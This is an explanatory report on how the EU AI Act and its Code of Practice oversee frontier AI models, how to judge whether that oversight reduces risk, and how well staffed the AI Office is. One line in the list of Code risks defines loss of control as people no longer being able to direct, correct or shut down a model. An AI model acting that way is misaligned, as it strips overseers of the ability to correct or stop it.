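# Indicators for judging whether EU AI Act oversight reduces frontier AI risk

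## What the AI Act requires of powerful models and who enforces it

The AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and regulates them according to their use. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it classes other uses as high-risk, including software that sifts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, large trained networks that can each support a chatbot, a coding tool and a search engine at the same time. That chapter also sets the duties for the most powerful models, and the Commission, not national authorities, enforces those duties.

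### Which models the rules cover

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition is reproduced in *Article 55*, part of an annotated copy of the law hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The working test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is whether a model was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

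Heavier duties apply to a much smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, commonly called "frontier models". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models and has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

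A general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute, the law also sets a computation threshold. Under *Article 51*, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, unless shown otherwise, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. This is 100 times the threshold in the Commission's working test for whether a model is general-purpose.

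The training compute threshold is a proxy for a model's capabilities, and a more efficient developer may reach the same capabilities with less computation. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and requires it to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Open-source models with systemic risk also carry the additional obligations, according to the Commission's FAQ.

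### The four duties

Article 55 sets out what a provider of such a model must do beyond the paperwork that applies to everyone:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
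3. Keep track of serious incidents, meaning events that lead to one of the grave harms defined in the Act, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Providers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model. These duties are broad, and Article 55 attaches no numbers to them. It does not prohibit any capability or set a maximum level of risk. Because it relies on terms like "adequate" and "state of the art", most of the practical detail is left to a second document.

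### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few with systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* records that OpenAI's o3 was among the examples of covered models given when the safety and security chapter was presented. Developers have since built much more advanced models, which the same text has to cover.

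Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn the four duties into ten commitments. The Code specifies four risks that a signatory, meaning a provider that has signed all or part of it, must examine for every covered model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model helps someone to make or use such a weapon;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the model;
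- cyber offence: the model makes serious cyberattacks easier or larger;
- harmful manipulation: the model is used to distort what people believe or do, at scale or in high-stakes settings.

Signatories must also search for systemic risks outside this list. For each of the four listed risks, they must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached.

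Providers record most of this work in two documents. A Safety and Security Framework sets out the provider's standing method for assessing systemic risks and deciding which are acceptable. A Model Report applies that method to one model, describes its risks, tests and safeguards, and gives the provider's reasons for going ahead with it. Providers send both documents to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

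The AI Office can still find that a company that has signed the Code has broken the law. The Code's own objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also denies that codes of practice give a presumption of conformity, under which regulators would assume that a company following the Code also follows the Act. Under Article 55, that presumption comes from following harmonised standards, the formal European technical standards that may one day replace the Code. These texts conflict with the claim by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that signatories enjoy the presumption. According to the Commission, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

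### Who signed and who did not

The latest available version of the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and a number of smaller firms. The list was longer at first. A news report on Newswav, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, gave 26 names, and at least one company on an earlier Commission list, Accexible, no longer appears. The total is a weak indicator of frontier risk, and matters far less than which leading developers have signed, because many of the signatories are not known for models anywhere near the systemic-risk class.

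xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of Grok, is partly in. It announced in July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and it left out the other two. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For the dangers at issue in Article 55, xAI has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google.

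Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it would hold back new technology and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, Newswav reported. Google also raised concerns about innovation but signed. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also absent from the list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. If it provides a systemic-risk model, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Signatories have promised to give the AI Office particular documents at particular times. For Meta, which has not signed, the Office has only the four duties of Article 55 and whatever proof the company offers.

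### When the duties and powers began

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
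| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk systems begin, in two stages |

Providers of general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. Under the amended Article 113, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on these models applied from August 2025, but the article on fines for their providers did not. The Commission's investigative powers are in another chapter, which also took effect later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the interval as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office towards compliance. By early December 2026, the enforcement powers had been in force for four months.

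The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, but it did change the Commission's role slightly. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, and the AI Office gains sole supervision of many AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The regulation also calls for the Office to have adequate resources, but these still depend on the EU budget.

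### Who enforces the rules

National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, but they have been slow to organise. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) found that only eight of the 27 member states had single points of contact in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Oversight of frontier models does not depend on these authorities, because the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

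The AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent agency, does this work. The Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so any decision against a provider comes from the EU's executive and carries political weight. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines under Articles 91 to 93 and 101.

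Two other bodies advise but cannot order a company to do anything. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects for their knowledge of AI. It supports the AI Office and can send a "qualified alert" that leads the Commission to place a model in the systemic-risk class. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, coordinates and advises. Like the Commission, it judged the Code an adequate tool.

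### Release without approval

Providers do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model, and the Office takes no part in the decision. Under the Code, a provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, tests the model against them and decides whether to proceed. If the model does not meet the criteria, the provider must hold it back, restrict it or add safeguards and assess it again.

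A signatory must finalize its Framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market and give the AI Office access within five business days, so the Office may have only about a week with a new Framework before launch. The Model Report isn't due until release. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, provided the signatory promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Office may therefore be reading about a model's risks after people across Europe have started using it.

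The Act is stricter about some high-risk systems, which need an assessment by an outside body before they can go on sale. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment where it supervises the system. The models these systems are built on need no such assessment before release, so oversight of them has to work through what providers expect the Office to do and what it does after release.

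### From a regulator's desk to fewer incidents

For this arrangement to reduce danger, several steps have to work. The AI Office needs enough skilled people, and enough access to models, to judge what providers tell it. Its staff then have to read the Frameworks and Model Reports closely enough to find the weak points. If a provider will not fix a weak point, the Commission has to order it to. The provider has to change how it tests, secures or releases its models, and the change has to make a model harder to misuse or less likely to slip out of human control. Safer models then have to lead to fewer or less severe incidents. A provider that expects a tough review can improve its safeguards before anyone orders it to, so a lack of orders does not by itself prove that oversight has failed.

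Each step between oversight and lower risk can succeed while the next one fails. A well-staffed AI Office can spend its time on guidelines and leave the reports half read. Careful reviewers can find a serious gap, but the Commission may decide that an order is not worth a dispute with the company or its home government. An order can lead a provider to run another round of tests without changing how it builds or releases the model. A company can spend heavily on a new safeguard that skilled attackers bypass within days. And if one provider's model does become much safer, attackers can switch to another, including an open model whose weights they downloaded before the AI Office had any powers.

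## How to tell evidence of lower risk from evidence of compliance

Each step between the AI Office's staff and a safer model produces observable facts, such as new hires, published frameworks, corrected reports, orders, test results and incidents. Any of these can serve as an indicator, meaning evidence of whether oversight lowers risk. But most are much better evidence that a provider has complied with the Act than that its models have become less dangerous.

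People who evaluate public programmes separate outputs from outcomes. An output is something the regulator or the provider produces, such as a guideline, a Model Report or a fine. An outcome is a change in danger or harm. Outputs come early and are easy to count, so it is tempting to treat them as proof of success. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) warned that EU enforcement could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains no safety information anyone can act on.

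### Four tests for an indicator

A good indicator of whether the Act reduces danger passes four tests:

1. It tracks danger. When the indicator changes, the likelihood or severity of harm usually changes too. The time that skilled testers need to get past a model's safeguards does fairly well here. The length of a Model Report does badly.
2. Somebody can observe it, preferably somebody other than the provider and the Commission.
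3. The Act caused it. This takes a judgement about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the Act.
4. It is hard to fake. Producing the signal should cost a company about as much as producing the safety it stands for.

Indicators that do well on one test often do badly on another. Anyone can read the published summary of a Safety and Security Framework, but a company can write a good one without changing how it trains or releases models. If a provider delayed a model because AI Office staff had found a hole in its testing, that would be far better evidence of lower risk, but neither the provider nor the AI Office has much reason to announce it. Counts of serious incidents are the closest to actual harm, but they also depend on how many people use AI and how readily companies report incidents.

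Official claims tend to be weakest on causation. The European Commission (2026), explaining what would change in August, wrote that the AI Office had already held technical compliance dialogues with providers "to improve their practices" on systemic risk. This describes the purpose of the meetings. To show that they changed providers' practices, the Commission would have to say what a provider did before a meeting, what it did afterwards, and why it would not have made the change anyway. The last is difficult to show because developers have other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, customers, laws elsewhere and their own worries about their models. Even though a safeguard that a company would have built anyway makes people safer, it isn't evidence that the Act reduced risk.

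### Early signals, late signals and measures that become targets

Leading indicators, such as staffing, test results and the strength of a safeguard, change before harm occurs. They leave time to act, but they rely on assumptions, for example that more testing leads to fixes and that the fixes work against real attackers. Lagging indicators, such as incidents and financial losses, change after harm occurs and need fewer assumptions. For the gravest harms on the Code's list, such as a biological attack, they come too late to be of much use, and the number of incidents may stay at zero for years whether or not oversight works.

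An indicator can also lose its value once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. American pollution data are an example. Large factories must report their releases of certain chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, but only for chemicals they use above a threshold amount. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, used the fuller records kept in Massachusetts to study what happens when a factory's use of a chemical drops below the threshold.

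In one hypothetical example, a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has fallen below the reporting threshold. Its reported releases have dropped from 1,000 pounds to 495, but the true figure could be as high as 995. Stavins and Miller estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts may have come from factories dropping below the thresholds. Rankings based on reported releases could also put a factory in the wrong quartile 45% of the time.

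The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training computation exceeds a threshold, and this could distort a count of such models in the same way. A developer that kept its training runs just under the threshold would lower the count without making any model safer, unless the Commission designated those models anyway.

### How far one observation should change a judgement

Probability theory gives a way to compare strong and weak indicators. Suppose that oversight either works, meaning that it has made frontier models less dangerous than they would have been without the Act, or does not work. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if oversight works, divided by its probability if oversight does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, then says:

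odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and 75% means 3 to 1. The table starts from odds of 1 to 1. Nobody has measured the probabilities in it, which are illustrative and serve only to compare kinds of evidence.

| Observation | Probability if oversight works | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief that oversight works, starting from 50% |
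|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider publishes a framework | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | about 53% |
| A provider changes a release after an AI Office finding | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | about 91% |
| Nobody sees such a change | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 | about 42% |

Most large providers would publish a framework under either hypothesis, since signatories have promised to write one and a public version looks responsible. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or 1.12, so publication raises even odds only to 1.12 to 1, or 53%. A changed release is stronger evidence. Even a capable regulator would seldom cause a change that outsiders could see, so the probability of seeing one if oversight works is only 0.30. But such a change would hardly ever happen if oversight were failing, and the resulting ratio of 10 raises even odds to 10 to 1, or 91%. The absence of a visible change is mild evidence against the Act, because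 it was the more likely result under both hypotheses.

A change is weaker evidence if a company could have faked it or would have made it anyway. If companies often made cosmetic changes to please the AI Office, or presented delays they had already planned as responses to it, the probability of seeing a change under failed oversight might be 0.15. The ratio would then fall to 2, and the same observation would raise a starting probability of 50% only to about 67%.

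Secrecy also makes the absence of public cases weaker evidence. Suppose outsiders hear of only one changed release in three, whether or not oversight works. The probability of hearing of one falls to 0.10 if oversight works and 0.01 if it doesn't. The ratio is still 10, so a public case is just as persuasive, but hearing of none lowers a 50% starting probability that oversight works only to about 48%. A year without a catastrophe is even weaker evidence. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1% without effective oversight and 0.5% with it, a year without one would raise that 50% only to about 50.1%, even though the Act would have halved the risk.

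Many weak signals don't add up to strong evidence if they share a cause. Multiplying the likelihood ratio for ten published frameworks would raise a 50% probability to about 75%, but only if the ten were independent. They aren't, because the signatories are all following the same Code. Once an observer knows that the Code leads companies to write frameworks, the tenth framework adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

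### Workplace inspections and injuries

Research on workplace safety has faced the same problem of causation. American inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injury rates also usually fall back after a sudden rise, so a decline after an inspection may have happened anyway. Because of such problems, the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) cautions that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms can be highly inaccurate.

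Random inspections in California avoided this problem. Between 1996 and 2006 the state's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections harmed employment, sales or the firms' survival.

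Their choice of data mattered as much as the random selection. Levine (2012) explained the choice to a US House subcommittee, in testimony under the same title. Most earlier studies had relied on the injury logs that employers must keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the employer to keep better ones, so a successful inspection can raise the recorded injury rate. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records. Levine and colleagues instead used workers' compensation claims, because inspections give an employer no new reason to change what it records there.

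The study was close to a clinical trial but fell short of one because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample. They instead picked comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The US Department of Labor's review, which has the same title as the study, therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate, although it accepted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

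More important for the AI Act, the method cannot measure how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that no inspector visits, as Levine acknowledged. If the AI Office has much influence on frontier developers, a good part of it may come from the threat of scrutiny.

### Planning rules and toxic releases

The AI Act asks a provider to work out its own way of managing systemic risk and then to follow it, whereas safety inspectors can enforce specific rules about guards, ladders and exits. The Act's approach resembles management-based regulation, which *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) describes as directing organisations to plan towards a public goal while giving them flexibility in how they reach it. Critics could fairly ask whether making companies write plans changes anything.

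Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that this kind of regulation can reduce pollution. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Using records on just over 31,000 plants, Bennear compared those under the new rules with those in other states. The regulated plants cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to engage in source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less pollution. Stavins and Miller, whose research project produced the study, put the difference in releases at 30%. The analysis accounted for differences between plants, in other regulations and in the environmental preferences of each state's residents.

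*The Impact of Pollution Prevention* estimated that an average source-reduction project lowered releases of the targeted chemical by 9 to 16% in its first year, compared with other chemicals from the same plant and with the same chemical at other plants in the industry. So the rules led plants to take on more of these projects, and the projects reduced pollution. For frontier AI, comparable evidence would show that frameworks lead to particular safeguards and that those safeguards stop attacks.

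One weakness is that the factories reported their own releases. Bennear's comparison would be distorted if plants in states with planning rules dropped below reporting thresholds more often than plants elsewhere. Closer supervision can also raise or lower reported numbers. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, the direction depends on whether regulators can verify the reports.

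Stavins and Miller also worked out that such rules are likely to succeed only if planning is strongly connected with actual reductions in risk, and that they are most useful where the risk is hard to measure but planning is easy to see. Frontier AI risk is hard to measure, but it is much less certain that planning reduces it. A factory that studies where its chemics go may find waste it can save money by avoiding, while a developer that studies how its model could help someone build a weapon may find only safeguards that are expensive, annoy customers or don't work well.

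### Compliance that leaves conduct unchanged

Research on American anti-discrimination law is more pessimistic. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that when a law is vague about what it requires, organisations create visible structures, such as an equal-opportunity office or a complaints procedure. Courts may then treat these structures as proof of compliance, even if the employer hires and promotes people much as before. Symbolic compliance means meeting a rule in form without changing the conduct it targets.

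The AI Act's duties are broadly worded, which is the feature that worried Edelman, and the companies that must comply have much of the expertise needed to interpret them. If the AI Office came to judge providers by the quality of their frameworks, it could reward them for writing well rather than for reducing risk.

Bennear's findings and Edelman's argument are compatible. The factories had to report pounds of chemicals, and annual progress reports made it easier to compare plants. Fair treatment at work is harder to put into a single number. This suggests that planning duties are more likely to change conduct where there is an agreed measure of the harm. Frontier AI has no comparable measure, so in that respect its providers look more like Edelman's employers than Bennear's factories.

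### Who controls the evidence

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models mathematically how visible compliance and weak safety can coexist even when everyone acts rationally. In the model, an AI provider decides how auditable to make its product, meaning how easily others can check it, and how much to invest in mitigation, which directly lowers the chance of harm. Business customers buy the product only if its auditability reaches a set minimum, then decide how closely to monitor it.

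The provider then faces this expected penalty:

penalty scale × probability of harm × (evidence from the provider and its customers + independent audit)

Burnat and Davidson write the last two terms as p and Δ. The provider influences p, because evidence is more likely to emerge when its product is easier to check. The provider has no such influence over Δ, the ability of a regulator or other outsider to find things out independently.

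A provider stops at the minimum auditability that customers require, because any more would cost it money and make a penalty more likely. It invests in mitigation only as far as the expected penalty makes this worthwhile. Customers who cannot easily switch suppliers have little use for evidence of problems, so they monitor less, and the expected penalty falls further. The provider then meets the visible requirement in full but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society, a result Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

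Their worked example starts with a 0.60 chance of harm if the provider does nothing.

| Setting | Auditability | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audit | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is easier, no independent audit | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audit | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Auditability is the same in every row, so someone who judged the provider by how well it met the visible requirement would see no difference between a product with a 37% chance of causing harm and one with none. Independent audit accounts for most of the reduction in harm. In this example, an audit term of about 0.42 would remove the harm even if customers could not switch at all.

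Documentation still has value in the model, because raising the required minimum makes evidence of harm more likely to emerge, which leads the provider to do more. But documents the provider controls count mainly as auditability, even when they are legally required, whereas testing the regulator controls adds to independent audit. Burnat and Davidson apply this distinction to the AI Office's powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. An information request under Article 91 can obtain more of what the provider already has, while an evaluation under Article 92 can produce results the provider did not choose. A regulator would gain little from relying on testers with little access or independence, and Burnat and Davidson cite Suchman and Edelman's 1996 idea of "rational myths", practices that organisations adopt for legitimacy without evidence that they work.

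The model predicts that better outside access should narrow the gap between the performance providers report and the performance independent testers measure. This gap could become an indicator, because a provider cannot close it by writing better reports about an unsafe AI model, unless the provider can also influence the tests.

The model's zero chance of harm should not be taken literally, because Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, without fitting them to data, and their simple formula lets enough mitigation remove all harm. The model covers one provider and one round of decisions. It ties penalties to harm, although the Commission can also fine a provider for breaching its duties before any harm occurs. It also leaves out deliberate misuse of AI models, which is central to three of the four risks the Code lists. Attackers can keep looking for new weaknesses after the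 provider and the auditor have finished their work.

### What carries over to a handful of AI companies

The statistical methods mostly cannot be applied to the AI Act. Levine and colleagues had 818 workplaces and more than 5,500 yearly observations, yet their 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries ran from about 2% to about 18%. The AI Office supervises only a handful of companies in the systemic-risk class. These companies all came under the duties at the same time, which leaves no natural comparison group, and nobody keeps records of injuries from AI models comparable to workers' compensation records. Using companies that did not sign the Code as the comparison group would not solve the problem, because careful companies may be more likely to sign. Levine raised a similar objection to a voluntary American safety programme that advertised its members' low injury rates, since firms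 needed a low rate to join.

The best evidence will come from sources that providers don't write and AI Office supervision doesn't distort. Tests that outsiders run on the product as sold come closest to meeting both conditions. Records kept by victims of cyberattacks or their insurers might also help, although it can be hard to tell whether an attacker used AI, or which model.

Evaluators can also make comparisons within one company, as *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* did with targeted and untargeted chemicals. They could check whether safeguards have improved more for the four risks the Code lists than for other risks, or whether a provider offers a safer version of a model in Europe than elsewhere. Neither comparison fully isolates the Act's effect, because developers may have worked on weapons and cyberattacks first for their own reasons, and a company that improves a model because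 of the Act may well sell the improved version everywhere.

The AI Office could still use random selection on a small scale, to choose which claims in the Model Reports it checks in depth. This would give an unbiased estimate of how often providers' claims hold up, though there are too few reports for it to show how much the Act lowers risk. Providers would also have to prepare every claim knowing that the Office might check it.

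Evidence that oversight caused a reduction in risk will have to come mostly from well-documented single cases. A convincing case would include the provider's release plan, a dated finding by the AI Office, the change that followed, and an independent test showing that the changed model was harder to misuse. An earlier plan without the change is important because it shows what the provider intended before the Office stepped in. Improvements that providers make in advance because they expect questions will be harder to trace, and evidence of them would have to come from internal documents or the people who made the decisions.

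### What the Commission has to evaluate, and when

Article 112 of the Act obliges the Commission to evaluate the law at set intervals. The Digital Omnibus did not change this article: the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) goes straight from amendments to Article 111 to amendments to Article 113. These are the deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 112* that matter most for oversight of frontier models:

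| Deadline | What the Commission must evaluate |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | How the AI Office functions, whether its powers are sufficient, and whether it needs an upgrade or more resources |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether amendments could make supervision and governance more effective |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The regulation as a whole, including how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs a separate agency |
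| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the first years of application |

None of these reviews has to include a measure of the danger from frontier models. For the reports due every four years from 2028, the article requires specific attention to the resources of national authorities, fines imposed by member states, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. These are mainly inputs, outputs and economic data, and the first two concern national authorities, which do not supervise general-purpose models. The only paragraph that names general-purpose models is about standards for developing them with less energy.

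Under Article 112, the AI Office is to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels, but this work is tied to three lists, which cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices and systems that need extra transparency. None of the lists includes systemic-risk models. The article's closest reference to an outcome is a general instruction that the Commission should consider the effect of AI systems on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments.

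Article 56, as amended, requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor regularly whether participants in a code of practice achieve its objectives. Since the Code's safety chapter is about systemic risk, this monitoring could become an evaluation of outcomes, but the article sets no dates for it and names no measures.

The Commission will also be judging its own work, because the AI Office is one of its departments. Article 112 partly offsets this by requiring the Commission to take account of findings by the European Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", which could include independent researchers. Their evidence would need a baseline. Levine and colleagues could look up injury claims from before each inspection because insurers had already recorded them. Article 112 does not require anyone to record how easily people could misuse the frontier models of 2026,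 so a comparison in 2028 will depend on whether someone chose to test those models at the time or developers have kept them available.

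## Whether the AI Office has the staff, skills and model access it needs

The AI Office needs adequate staff, skills and model access for most of what the Act could achieve, but having them doesn't prove that risk has fallen. Inadequate capacity is stronger evidence that oversight is failing than adequate capacity is that oversight works. Suppose, for illustration, that the Office has a 95% chance of having adequate capacity if oversight works and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Someone who was 50% confident that oversight works would then become about 66% confident on learning that capacity was adequate, or about 9% confident on learning that it was inadequate. The 9% is probably a little too low, because a provider that can't tell how closely the Office reads its reports may take care anyway.

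### How many people the Office has

Public figures for the AI Office's size are counts of different things. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, a repost of the Commission's May 2024 press release, gives the launch figure. In December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss gave a much lower one in *Getting serious about AI rules*. Figures for 2025 appear in data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, an official EU page, and in Transformer's news report *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

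Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported what Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told an MEP in June 2026. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* and AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) gave figures just before enforcement began. Uuk (2026) relayed a later figure from the New York Times in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

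| Date | Whole AI Office | AI safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | not given | PubAffairs Bruxelles |
| December 2024 | about 85, with about 30 on the AI Act | not given | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | not given | data.europa.eu |
| September 2025 | more than 125 | not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 38 more people announced | 36 | AsiaOne; The Next Web |
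| September 2026 | not given | about 40 | Uuk |

The figure of 140 staff at launch seems to have been a planned total, since Voss found only about 85 people seven months later. The safety unit's drop from more than 40 people to 36 may mean that a few people left, or that the Commission counts people on short contracts or secondment whom The Next Web left out. Either way, the unit had roughly 40 people both when enforcement began and eight weeks later.

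If all 38 recruits were additional to the June figure, the whole Office would have about 180 staff. *The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026), an article that appears to be machine-written, puts the recruits at 40 and the new total at about 165, apparently by adding them to the older count of 125. It describes the new posts as a mix of technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. If that description is right, only some of the recruits will be able to test a model.

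Four of the AI Office's six units work on robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for societal good, and do not supervise frontier models. The other two are Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety. The Office's total staff can therefore grow without adding anyone to frontier oversight.

The Office's workload has also grown. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the Office in 2025, before the Digital Omnibus extended the Office's supervision to many AI systems. National authorities keep supervision of some of these systems, such as those used in policing and banking, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026).

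### Skills, pay and vacant posts

According to Virkkunen, most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise helps in assessing one of the Code's four listed risks, but judging whether a model could manipulate voters or help someone make a biological weapon takes other kinds of expertise.

The Office has made some strong appointments. Transformer's examples from the safety unit include Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the UK's AI Security Institute. But at least two people left the Office for that institute in 2025.

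Recruitment is slow for reasons the Office cannot fix alone. It advertised lightly taxed salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the Office faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that even if the Office had money to hire more people, the pool of European AI talent was "very small".

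In September 2025 the safety unit had no head and the Office had no lead scientific adviser. The adviser was to evaluate general-purpose models, and applications for the post had closed nine months earlier. That was more than a year ago, so the vacancies are better evidence of how the Commission hires than of who leads the work today. They still matter because providers' duties had already begun by then.

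### Beside the UK's AI Security Institute

Critics of the AI Office often compare it with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. The institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. That is about twice the AI Office's total of 125 at that time, and about six times the size of its safety unit of about 40.

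Neither ratio compares equivalent groups of staff. The first includes EU staff who fund robotics or promote AI in hospitals. The second leaves out the lawyers and technologists in the Office's compliance unit but counts everyone at the British institute. Comparing only technical staff is fairer. If more than half of a 40-person unit is technical, the EU has 21 to 40 technical staff there, and the UK has roughly two to four times as many. This comparison is still inexact because one figure is from 2026 and the other is from 2025.

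The UK institute also appears to be better funded than the AI Office. Transformer, citing the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reported that the institute started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million. Both figures seem to be founding sums rather than yearly budgets. The think tank's *The AI Safety Institute Network* adds that the UK has secured its institute's funding until 2030. *AI on a budget*, a report by the Australian news agency AAP, puts the institute's yearly budget at $120 million. That figure is probably in Australian dollars, which would still make one year's budget larger than the AI Office's whole founding sum.

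But the two bodies do different work. The British institute tests models before and after release and does basic safety research. It has no AI law to enforce, so it depends on companies' cooperation. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts and pay above normal civil service rates. The AI Office has to write guidance, read providers' reports and build cases that would stand up in court, so it needs lawyers as well as testers.

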